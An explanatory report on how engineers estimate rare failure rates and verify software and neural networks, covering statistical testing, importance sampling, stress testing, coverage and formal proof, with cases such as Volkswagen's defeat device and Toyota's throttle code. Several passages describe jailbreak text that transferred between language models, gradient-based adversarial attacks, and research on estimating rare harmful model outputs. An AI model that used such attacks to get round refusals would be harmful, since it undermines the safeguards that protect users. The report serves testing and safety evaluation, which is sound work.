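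A tester who started by treating every value of p as equally likely would need around 25,000 clean tests to get the same figure. The prior evidence helps even more with long-run predictions. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of handling another 1,000 demands without failure is at least 97 percent with the prior evidence, compared with 50 percent without it.

This result depends on the 90 percent confidence taken from the analysis. If the analysis justified only 50 percent, the bound after 1,000 tests would be about 28 in 100,000, seven times worse. The tests can do little to correct too much initial confidence, because a system with a low but unacceptable failure rate will usually pass them too.

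One possible justification is the developer's track record. If all n products made with a method were faultless, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will be faultless at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90 percent. But somebody has to establish that each of the eight earlier products was faultless, which is the same problem as establishing it for the new one. The new product must also be similar to the old ones, and software engineers have no agreed way to measure similarity.

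A mathematical proof can be stronger evidence, although it may contain a mistake. Fox also warned that a proof covers only the conditions its specification anticipates. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but could not yet do so for any. Proof tools have improved greatly since then, but the limit Fox described remains.

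The most direct check is to measure how often assessors who express 90 percent confidence are right. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed studying such judgements experimentally. Assessors may do poorly on this check. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be extremely rare are often wrong, though not through dishonesty.

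For a neural network, 90 percent confidence in "no faults" usually can't be justified. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) assumes that vision systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. A weaker claim would be almost as useful. If an analyst could justify 90 percent confidence that the network fails less than once in a million demands, the bound after 1,000 tests without a failure would still be about 4 in 100,000. But evidence for even this weaker claim is hard to find. According to the National Academies, formal methods do not scale to large networks and it is unclear how to specify something like "there is a car in this image", so engineers have to rely on testing, even for the prior evidence that was supposed to reduce the amount of testing.

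### When the estimate stops applying

A system's failure rate depends on where it is used. Suppose the X-ray program misreads one in ten scans of children and one in 1,000 of the rest. At the first hospital, where children make up 1 percent of scans, it fails about 2 times in 1,000. At a hospital where they make up 30 percent, it fails about 31 times in 1,000. A tester who recorded the results for children separately could have predicted this, but she could not have done so for a group missing from her sample. The National Academies describe this as a frequent problem when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital moves to one that treats, say, military veterans or rural patients.

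An update also weakens the estimate, because the failure-free record comes from the old version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault with no limit on how much harm it does, and that ruling this out from the system's behaviour alone requires another long run without failures. Developers who release software every few weeks never get such a run from any one version. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many releases because, the company argues, splitting the data would leave too little for comparison. Waymo uses a separate safety review to approve each new version.

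Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, and in November 2025 the company finished installing corrected software across the fleet. A year later the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. That count alone doesn't show that the software failed to improve, since the fleet and the attention on it may both have grown. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so a fault of this kind can persist in a fleet with an excellent crash record.

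The 3/n rule also requires independent tests. Ten thousand video frames from one sunny drive provide much less evidence than 10,000 frames from different drives, because a car that handles the first frame well will probably handle the next one too.

Independence matters even more when engineers use several systems to check each other. In Butler and Finelli's example, three separately written programs vote on each output, and each program fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. With one run per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as 1 in 100. Measuring how often the programs fail together would take as much testing as the original problem.

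Experiments suggest that it is unsafe to assume separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs. But if all the failures occur on the hardest 1 percent of inputs, where each program fails one time in ten, they fail together once in 10,000 runs. A hospital that uses a second AI model to check the first should expect the two models' failures to overlap in a similar way, especially if both were trained on the same kind of scans.

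### The Volkswagen emissions case

Tests can also mislead because the system behaves differently during testing. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official US test for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. In that test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The results were genuine and showed that the cars could meet the limit under those conditions.

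In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so the instruments or diesel engines in general were unlikely to be the cause.

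The road tests showed that the laboratory results did not represent ordinary driving, but several causes were still possible. Volkswagen told regulators that the high readings came from technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulators then retested the updated cars and found that emissions on the road were still too high. They also repeated one part of the laboratory test over and over, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the run continued. None of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the results. When regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a better explanation, the company admitted in September 2015 that its software detected the test. It later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

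No number of standard laboratory runs would have exposed this. More runs would have lowered the 3/n bound on the failure rate, but only for cars following the official schedule. The high emissions depended on conditions, similar to the hidden triggers discussed earlier, that the schedule never included.

In *How They Did It*, Moritz Contag and colleagues (2017) worked out the details from the engine computer's firmware. The code compared the distance the car had travelled since the engine started with the time elapsed. If the result stayed within limits that matched an official test, the computer kept the cleaner settings. Once the result went outside those limits, the computer switched to settings that let out more nitrogen oxides. The firmware's documentation described the function as a way to control engine noise.

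This ruled out wear, weather or poor calibration as the main explanation, which the emissions measurements alone could not do. But the code didn't show how much pollution came out of the exhaust. Without the road tests, an analyst would have had little reason to look closely at a function labelled as noise control.

Once the researchers knew the pattern, they could search for it without driving the cars. They wrote a program to check about 900 firmware images and found a possible defeat device, the regulators' term for such software, in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. They also found a simpler one in the Fiat 500X, which ran its emissions controls fully only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, roughly the length of many official tests.

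## Searching for failures with and without access to the internals

Contag and his colleagues could check hundreds of firmware images because they already knew what the defeat device looked like. Testers more often know only what a failure looks like from outside, such as a collision, and have to search for the conditions that cause it. A directed search can find rare failures much faster than random testing, even without access to the internals.

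*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso and colleagues, 2020) divides safety validation into three tasks: finding conditions that make a system fail, finding the most likely such conditions, and estimating how often the system fails. It covers methods that treat the system as a black box inside a simulator, because real tests can be dangerous and many systems are too complex for formal proof. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) brings together validation methods from several fields.

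### Adaptive stress testing

Suppose engineers want to know how a delivery drone might crash while landing in gusty wind. They have a simulator, and weather records tell them how probable each strength of gust is. In adaptive stress testing, a search program takes control of the simulated wind:

1. At each second of the landing, the program chooses a gust and the simulator works out how the drone responds.
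2. The program's reward is the logarithm of the gust's probability, so it loses a little for an ordinary gust and a lot for an extreme one.
3. If the drone lands safely, the program pays a large penalty, which is usually smaller if the drone came close to crashing.
4. Over many landings, the program learns by trial and error which gusts earn the highest total. This is reinforcement learning.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best-scoring run is the most likely path to a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) addresses systems such as self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance. These systems operate in surroundings too unpredictable for engineers to eliminate every failure, so it matters which failures are likely. The search needs no knowledge of the drone's software, but it needs a realistic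 simulator and good wind data.

The most likely path to a crash can belong to a rare kind of crash. Suppose a landing lasts five seconds, with one gust each second, and the gusts are independent and normally distributed. The drone crashes if any one gust reaches 5 standard deviations or if all five reach 2. A path with five gusts of exactly 2 is about 12 times as likely as one with a single gust of 5 and four seconds of calm, so the search will return the five-gust path. But single-gust crashes are more than 200 times as common, at about 1.4 per million landings against 6 per billion, because the big gust can come in any second and the other four gusts can take almost any value. Engineers can use the path to start repairing the drone, but they need another method to estimate how often it will crash.

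### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate by testing mostly in conditions where failure is likely, then correcting for that choice. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in real use, and q(x) their probability in testing. After n tests, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ 1[failure] · p(x)/q(x)

where 1[failure] is 1 if the system fails the test and 0 if it passes. If the tester simulates storms 1,000 times as often as they really occur, each failure in a storm counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average, the estimate equals the true failure rate, provided that every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the tests.

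Suppose a system fails whenever a normally distributed disturbance exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million runs. Ten thousand ordinary tests would have a 99 percent chance of showing no failures. The tester instead draws disturbances from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, with the same spread as the real one, so about half of her tests fail. The weight p(x)/q(x), which is the real probability density divided by the one she samples from, is e^(11.28 − 4.75x).

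If her first four draws are 3.6, 4.1, 4.9 and 5.3, the system passes the first two tests, which count as zero. The failure at 4.9 counts as 6.2 millionths and the one at 5.3 as 0.9 millionths. Dividing the total by four gives an estimated failure rate of 1.8 in a million, which is the right order of magnitude. About 540 tests reduce the standard error to 10 percent of the true rate, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 98 million.

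This example is easy because the tester knew where to centre her draws. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) give the ideal choice of q, which draws only failures, in proportion to how often they occur. Every draw would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so a single test would be enough to find that rate. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure rate, so Lipkis and Agogino approximate the distribution using failures that adaptive stress testing has found.

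The cross-entropy method searches for failures in stages. The tester draws 1,000 disturbances from the real distribution, keeps the 100 that bring the system closest to failing, and centres the next round on their average. In the example, the centre moves from 0 to about 1.75 and then to 3.5, where roughly one draw in nine is a failure. Moss, in a Stanford thesis on stress testing, points out that the method needs enough simulator runs to fit the distribution well and may get stuck in the wrong region. It also needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. The combination lock described earlier has no such measure, because it stays shut until every digit is correct.

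A poor choice of q can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose the system also fails when the disturbance is below −4 standard deviations, which happens about 32 times in a million runs. A tester who draws around +4.75 will practically never sample that region. Her estimate will converge on one in a million, although the true rate is about 33 times higher. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because about one draw in a billion billion would land in the missing region and carry an enormous weight. An error in p also matters. If the standard deviation of the real disturbances is 5 percent larger than she assumed, the failure rate in the original example triples.

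Researchers have applied these methods to much more complicated systems. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes simulated tests of an entire driving system, including its neural networks, in which the test distribution adapts as results come in. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model that predicts where a system will fail, and use it for all three tasks in Corso's survey. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the choice of disturbance depends on the system's current state. This gave more accurate estimates of the failure rate on four test systems than ordinary sampling or earlier forms of importance sampling.

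### How a gradient directs the search

An analyst with a neural network's weights can use the gradient to calculate which changes to the input bring the network closer to failing, instead of finding them by trial and error. Suppose an image classifier receives a photograph of a stop sign as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1 (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) and scores "stop sign" 5 points above "speed limit". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the gradient of this lead with respect to each number is either +0.005 or −0.005.

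The analyst lowers every number with a positive gradient by 0.01 and raises the others by 0.01. Each change reduces the lead by only 0.00005, but together they reduce it by 7.5 points, and the classifier now labels the image "speed limit". A person would see almost no difference in the picture. If she had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the lead would typically have moved by about 0.02. In a real classifier the gradient changes as the image changes, so she would take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

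A tester without the weights can estimate the same gradient by changing one input number at a time and watching the scores, but this takes more than 150,000 queries for each step. Methods that change many numbers at once need fewer. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues made a standard image classifier give a wrong answer of their choice for 99 percent of images, with a median of 11,550 queries per image, when they could see the probability it assigned to each answer. When they could see only its top answer, the median rose to about 2.7 million. Searches that use the true gradient typically take tens or hundreds of steps, so in this case internal access mostly reduces the number of queries, and seeing the probabilities also reduces it substantially.

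Testers who can't access a model's internals can sometimes use another model's gradients to search for failures. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open models to find text that made those models answer requests they would normally refuse. They then tried the same text on commercial models whose weights they did not have. It worked more than 80 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 but about 2 percent of the time on Claude 2. The high figure may be partly because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. All these models are now obsolete, but the wide range suggests that a tester can't assume a failure will transfer, or conclude much if it doesn't.

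### What a failed search shows

Once a tester finds a failure, other people can check it by running the system on the same input, without having to trust her method. If the failure was found in a simulator, engineers still have to reproduce it on the real system, because the simulator may be wrong. A failure shows that the system can fail, but not how often it will. The precise pattern of changes in the stop-sign example almost never appears in ordinary photographs, so the result matters mainly if someone might produce such a pattern deliberately.

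A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the search may be weak. A tester who tried a million random changes to the stop-sign picture would find no failures, although a single step along the gradient would cause one. The 3/n rule would still give her a bound on the failure rate for random changes of that size. A directed search doesn't provide such a bound, because its inputs don't represent any distribution that users will meet.

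Developers often train a model on the failures they find, which makes later searches of the same kind less successful. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that this training generally protects poorly against other search methods. Like the cross-entropy method, a gradient search can also fail when a network's output barely changes until a complete trigger is present, because the gradient then gives little indication of which way to move.

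### Estimating rare outputs without finding one

Wu and Hilton wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to prevent AI systems from behaving in ways their developers did not intend. They wanted to estimate the probability of a rare output even when a search can't find an input that produces it. This is possible for the cryptographic hash function SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that string as 1 in 2^256 by treating the output as random.

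Wu and Hilton tested the idea on three small language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a score. They fed the models random sequences of several kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would get the highest score. They chose tokens for which this probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, as measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no input that gave the token the highest score.

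The two importance sampling methods used gradients to predict how much each possible replacement token would raise the target's score. They then sampled inputs with more of the tokens predicted to raise it, and weighted the samples to correct for this oversampling. One method treated each position in the text separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens that raised the score together, and it did better on the larger models.

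Extrapolation from activations can estimate the probability of a target output without finding an input that produces it. The best version recorded the activations just before the output on random inputs and split each set into two parts, one along a direction that favoured the target and one containing the rest. It then combined every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the fraction of these that produce the target. It is reliable only if the two parts are independent, as in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of programs that check each other.

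Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, while one ten times too high has an error of 1.4. This heavier penalty for underestimates suits a safety test. Both kinds of importance sampling performed best, followed by the extrapolation method with recombined parts. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token, which Wu and Hilton treated as equivalent to ordinary sampling.

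This ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton handled estimates of zero, which make their score infinite. They adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and kinds of input but a score that allows zeros. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found a suitable input.

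Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, the estimated probability is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the others on two models and tied with the extrapolation method on the third. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. A hospital that wants to avoid missing a dangerous failure might therefore prefer extrapolation, even though it is less accurate overall.

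A single token is a very limited kind of failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell and colleagues consider whole answers, estimating how often a model would respond harmfully if someone asked it the same question many times. They sample from a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often. They then use each answer's probability under both versions to weight the samples and estimate the original model's rate.

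In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues measure how likely each question in a small test set is to produce a bad output, then extrapolate from the most likely ones to the much larger number of questions in deployment. This requires output probabilities but not the model's activations. Their forecasts worked for behaviour that never crossed the chosen threshold in testing, but depended heavily on the shape they assumed for the extreme values. An alternative shape that moderately underestimated those values led to very large underestimates of how often the behaviour would occur.

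### Calculating the rate from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on estimates that run few or no inputs through the network. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the potential gain with a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analyst can show from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, she can measure each one separately with about 3 million samples in total and multiply the probabilities to get one in 10^18. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 runs. But if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance, whenever one condition occurs, that the other two occur with it, the true probability is one in a billion, a billion times her estimate. Her 3 million samples would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, so she has to establish independence from the structure.

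The first detailed results are for simple, untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate the averages, spreads and correlations of the first layer's activations. The method repeats this for each later layer up to the output. To improve accuracy, it also tracks how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

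On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method sometimes took less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, its error was under 30 percent for events with a probability of roughly 1 in 570,000, where sampling is worse than guessing zero. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

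These results don't yet help anyone who needs to test a working AI system, because training creates patterns in the weights that the method doesn't track. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that the estimator will need extra information about which patterns matter, updated at every step of training. Nobody has yet shown how to produce that information in general. A researcher at the center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

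The same researcher explains why the final weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code would uncover more than its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, having the weights would give an analyst no advantage over a black-box tester. ARC therefore plans to record the network's structure as it forms during training. This would require what auditors call outside-the-box access, meaning information about how a system was built and is used. The developer would have to start collecting this information before the model was finished.

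## Checking code and networks from the inside

Ordinary programs are easier to analyse from the inside than neural networks, because people wrote them to a plan. Engineers measure coverage, which is how much of the code their tests have run, and for the most critical programs they sometimes prove that the code meets its specification. Researchers have tried both methods on neural networks, and proof has worked better than coverage, although so far only for fairly small networks and narrow properties.

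### Structural coverage

Structural coverage is the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. In the thermostat example, a coverage tool would have shown that the line shutting the heating off after twelve hours had never run. On Volkswagen's firmware, the tool would have shown that the official emissions test never reached the settings for ordinary driving, but also listed a lot of harmless code that the test missed.

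Suppose an aircraft's software opens the spoilers, panels on the wings that help the aircraft slow down after landing, whenever "(A and B) or C" is true. A means that the wheels are on the ground, B that the pilot has closed the throttle, and C that a mechanic has turned on a test switch. Engineers commonly use three measures of coverage:

- Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. One test in which the spoilers open is enough.
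- Branch coverage requires every decision to come out both ways, so a second test must leave the spoilers shut.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own.

Trying every combination of A, B and C takes eight tests, but four are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: on the ground | B: throttle closed | C: test switch on | Spoilers |
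|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | open |
| 2 | false | true | false | shut |
| 3 | true | false | false | shut |
| 4 | true | false | true | open |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and give different decisions, so changing A alone can change the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of conditions. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC usually needs 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

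MC/DC catches mistakes that branch coverage misses. If the programmer forgot B and wrote "A or C", tests 1 and 2 would pass and give full branch coverage, but test 3 would fail because the spoilers would open with the engines still at power. MC/DC can also miss mistakes, and no coverage measure can show that code is missing. Suppose the specification says that the spoilers must stay shut if the test switch is on during a normal landing, and the programmer overlooked this. Only a test with A, B and C all true would expose the fault, and it isn't among the four.

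DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for airborne software, bases its coverage requirement on the harm a failure could cause. Software whose failure could be catastrophic needs MC/DC. The next level down needs branch coverage (called decision coverage in the standard), the level below that needs statement coverage, and software whose failure would have only minor effects needs none.

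Engineers working to the standard write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests reached. If no test reached a piece of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no known purpose. Coverage therefore checks the tests and the requirements. It doesn't provide a failure rate, and nobody has a formula for converting full MC/DC into an equivalent of the billion hours of flight that Butler and Finelli showed testing can't achieve.

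Coverage can also guide a search. Suppose the combination lock described earlier runs on a program that checks one digit at a time. Each correct digit takes the program to a new line, so a tester who can see which lines run can find the combination digit by digit, in at most 60 attempts instead of a million. Testing programs called fuzzers work this way. They make random changes to inputs and keep the ones that reach new lines. The method fails if the lock compares all six digits at once, because the tester then sees nothing new until the whole combination is right.

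### Toyota's throttle software

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither fault seemed to explain, which led people to suspect the software that controlled the throttle. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate.

NASA's team had about ten months and access to the source code. They concentrated on the 2005 Camry, whose throttle software had roughly 280,000 lines. They searched the code with automatic analysis tools, built models of parts of it, and tested the hardware. They found that two particular sensor faults occurring together could open the throttle without setting off a warning, but they found no sign that this had caused the reported incidents. In their report, published in February 2011, they warned that failing to find proof of an electronic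 cause did not mean that one was impossible. The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and announced that there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas.

Lawyers for injured drivers later obtained the source code, and their experts studied it for well over a year in a guarded room. One of them, the software engineer Michael Barr, testified in 2013 in an Oklahoma case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed, killing a passenger and badly injuring the driver. Barr reported several weaknesses:

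- The main processor's memory had no hardware protection against flipped bits, although NASA's team had understood that it did.
- One area of working memory could fill to 94 percent, where Toyota had estimated 41 percent, and some functions could push it further. An overflow would overwrite data that the operating system needed.
- A single flipped bit could stop a task that controlled the throttle and also ran many of the safety checks. The monitor that was supposed to notice a stopped task could miss it.

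When Barr's side deliberately stopped this task in a running Camry, the throttle could stay open. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

Whether the software caused that crash remains disputed. Toyota blamed the driver and pointed out that nobody had shown the failure happening in a real incident. Barr answered that the failure would leave no trace, because switching off the engine clears the memory. The source code is still confidential, so outsiders can't check either side's reading.

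The source code showed how a memory error could open the throttle, but not how often bits flip in Camrys or whether one flipped on that road in 2007. That would have required what Creel calls run transparency, and the car kept no record that would provide it. Higher test coverage might not have helped either, since tests can run every branch of a program without a memory error occurring. NASA's mistaken belief about the memory also mattered, because interpreting code correctly requires knowledge of the machine that runs it.

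### Neuron coverage

Ordinary coverage measures are almost useless for a neural network. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

where ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. One test runs every line of a program that computes y. The same is nearly true of an image classifier with millions of weights, because its program performs the same multiplications and additions for every image.

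Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed an alternative, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of a network's units that become active, meaning they exceed some threshold, in at least one test. In the small network, the input (1, 0) activates the first unit and (0, 1) the second, so two tests give full coverage. Pei and colleagues also used gradients to alter images until several networks trained for the same task disagreed about them and inactive units became active. They found thousands of errors this way, including cases where driving networks steered towards a guard rail. But searching for disagreement could have found many of these errors without neuron coverage.

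Three years later, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage was a useful measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They generated sets of test images to increase neuron coverage and found that increasing it exposed fewer errors, made the images look less natural, and spread the errors less evenly over the possible labels.

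Studies since then mostly agree. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), by Yang, Shi and colleagues, repeated another group's critical experiments with a larger network and sharper images, and confirmed that coverage-driven methods exposed fewer errors than ordinary gradient searches. Yuan, Pang and Wang had better results in 2023 with a measure based on the distribution of a whole layer's activations. In the same year, however, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, compared white-box coverage measures with a black-box measure that scores a set of test images by how much they differ from each other. They report that the black-box measure predicted the number of faults a test set would find much better than the white-box measures did, and took less time to compute.

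A likely reason is that a network's behaviour isn't divided among its units the way a program's is divided among its lines. A line that has never run may contain a rule that nobody has checked. A unit that has never been active doesn't indicate a similar gap in testing, because the network's output depends on combinations of activations. Even a unit that one photograph has activated may contribute to an error on the next. Internal access helps with testing only if the analyst measures something inside the network that is connected to its failures.

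### Proving a property of a small network

A proof covers every input in a stated range. Suppose the output y of the small network must never exceed 1.5. An engineer could test a million pairs of values for a and b and still leave infinitely many untested.

The simplest method of proof is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single number:

1. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1, and so does b − a.
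2. ReLU turns each of these ranges into 0 to 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This doesn't prove that y stays below 1.5. The method handles each unit separately, so it allows for both to equal 1 at once, which can't happen because one is always 0 when the other is positive.

The engineer can recover the lost information by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the second unit is 0 and y equals a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first unit is 0 and y equals b − a, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the property holds.

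A proof method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Interval arithmetic is sound because the range it computes always contains every output the network can produce. It is also loose, because that range can be much wider than the range of actual outputs. When a loose method fails to prove a property, the property may still be true, so the failure is not evidence of a fault in the network.

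Splitting on every unit whose sign is uncertain removes the looseness, but each such unit can double the number of cases. With 300 uncertain units, there could be 2^300 cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking networks of this kind is as hard as a family of logic problems for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

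Modern tools postpone splitting by using tighter bounds. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2. Putting this line in place of both units gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

because a and b cancel out. This proves the property without splitting, by keeping track of how the two units depend on the same inputs. Straight lines can be loose too. When a equals b the true output is 0, but the bound still allows 1, and in a deep network such gaps add up from layer to layer. A tool therefore computes the linear bounds first, splits one uncertain unit if they are inconclusive, and computes them again for each half. This is called branch and bound.

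### The collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex became known for its use on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Engineers trained 45 prototype networks, about 3 megabytes in total, to replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

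Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". Reluplex delayed splitting by letting its trial solution break the ReLU rule for some units. It repaired these units as it went, and split only on a unit that needed many repairs. Even so, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

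Current tools solve these problems easily. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems (four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each) with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property.

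One entrant, SobolBox, treats each network as a black box. It samples evenly across the inputs and then searches around the highest and lowest outputs. It found 42 of the 47 counterexamples, which suggests that internal access makes little difference to finding failures in a network with only five inputs. It also reports a property as proved if its search finds no counterexample, which isn't sound. None of its 115 "proved" answers on ACAS Xu was wrong in 2026, but the organisers of the previous year's competition counted 437 wrong answers from SobolBox when they allowed a small margin for rounding (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

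Even a complete set of proofs for ACAS Xu would cover only the advice it gives. Whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on how accurate the sensors are, how quickly the aircraft receiving the advice can turn, and what the other aircraft does.

### What the best verifiers can solve

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. It uses linear bounds with branch and bound, as do the other leading tools, and runs the calculations on a graphics processor. Its results on some of the tasks show the range of sizes and properties:

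| Task | Weights per network | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice follows stated rules | 186 of 186 |
| Indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label survives a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Generated road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | The estimated distance matches the intended one | 20 of 21 |
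| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |

Many of the problems are fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Kaulen entered as a baseline, solved 1,551 of them. The camera movement in the third row can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

The number of weights in a network is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only 125 of 200 on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. Some of the VGG-16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel, while the designers of the transformer problems had removed the easy ones. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are also harder to bound because they combine their activations in more complicated ways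 than ReLU networks do.

Most image problems concern local robustness, meaning that the label of one photograph stays the same however its pixels are changed within a given limit. A proof of local robustness is much stronger than a failed search for errors because it covers every change within the limit. Random changes to the stop-sign picture, for example, missed an error that existed. But each proof applies to only one photograph.

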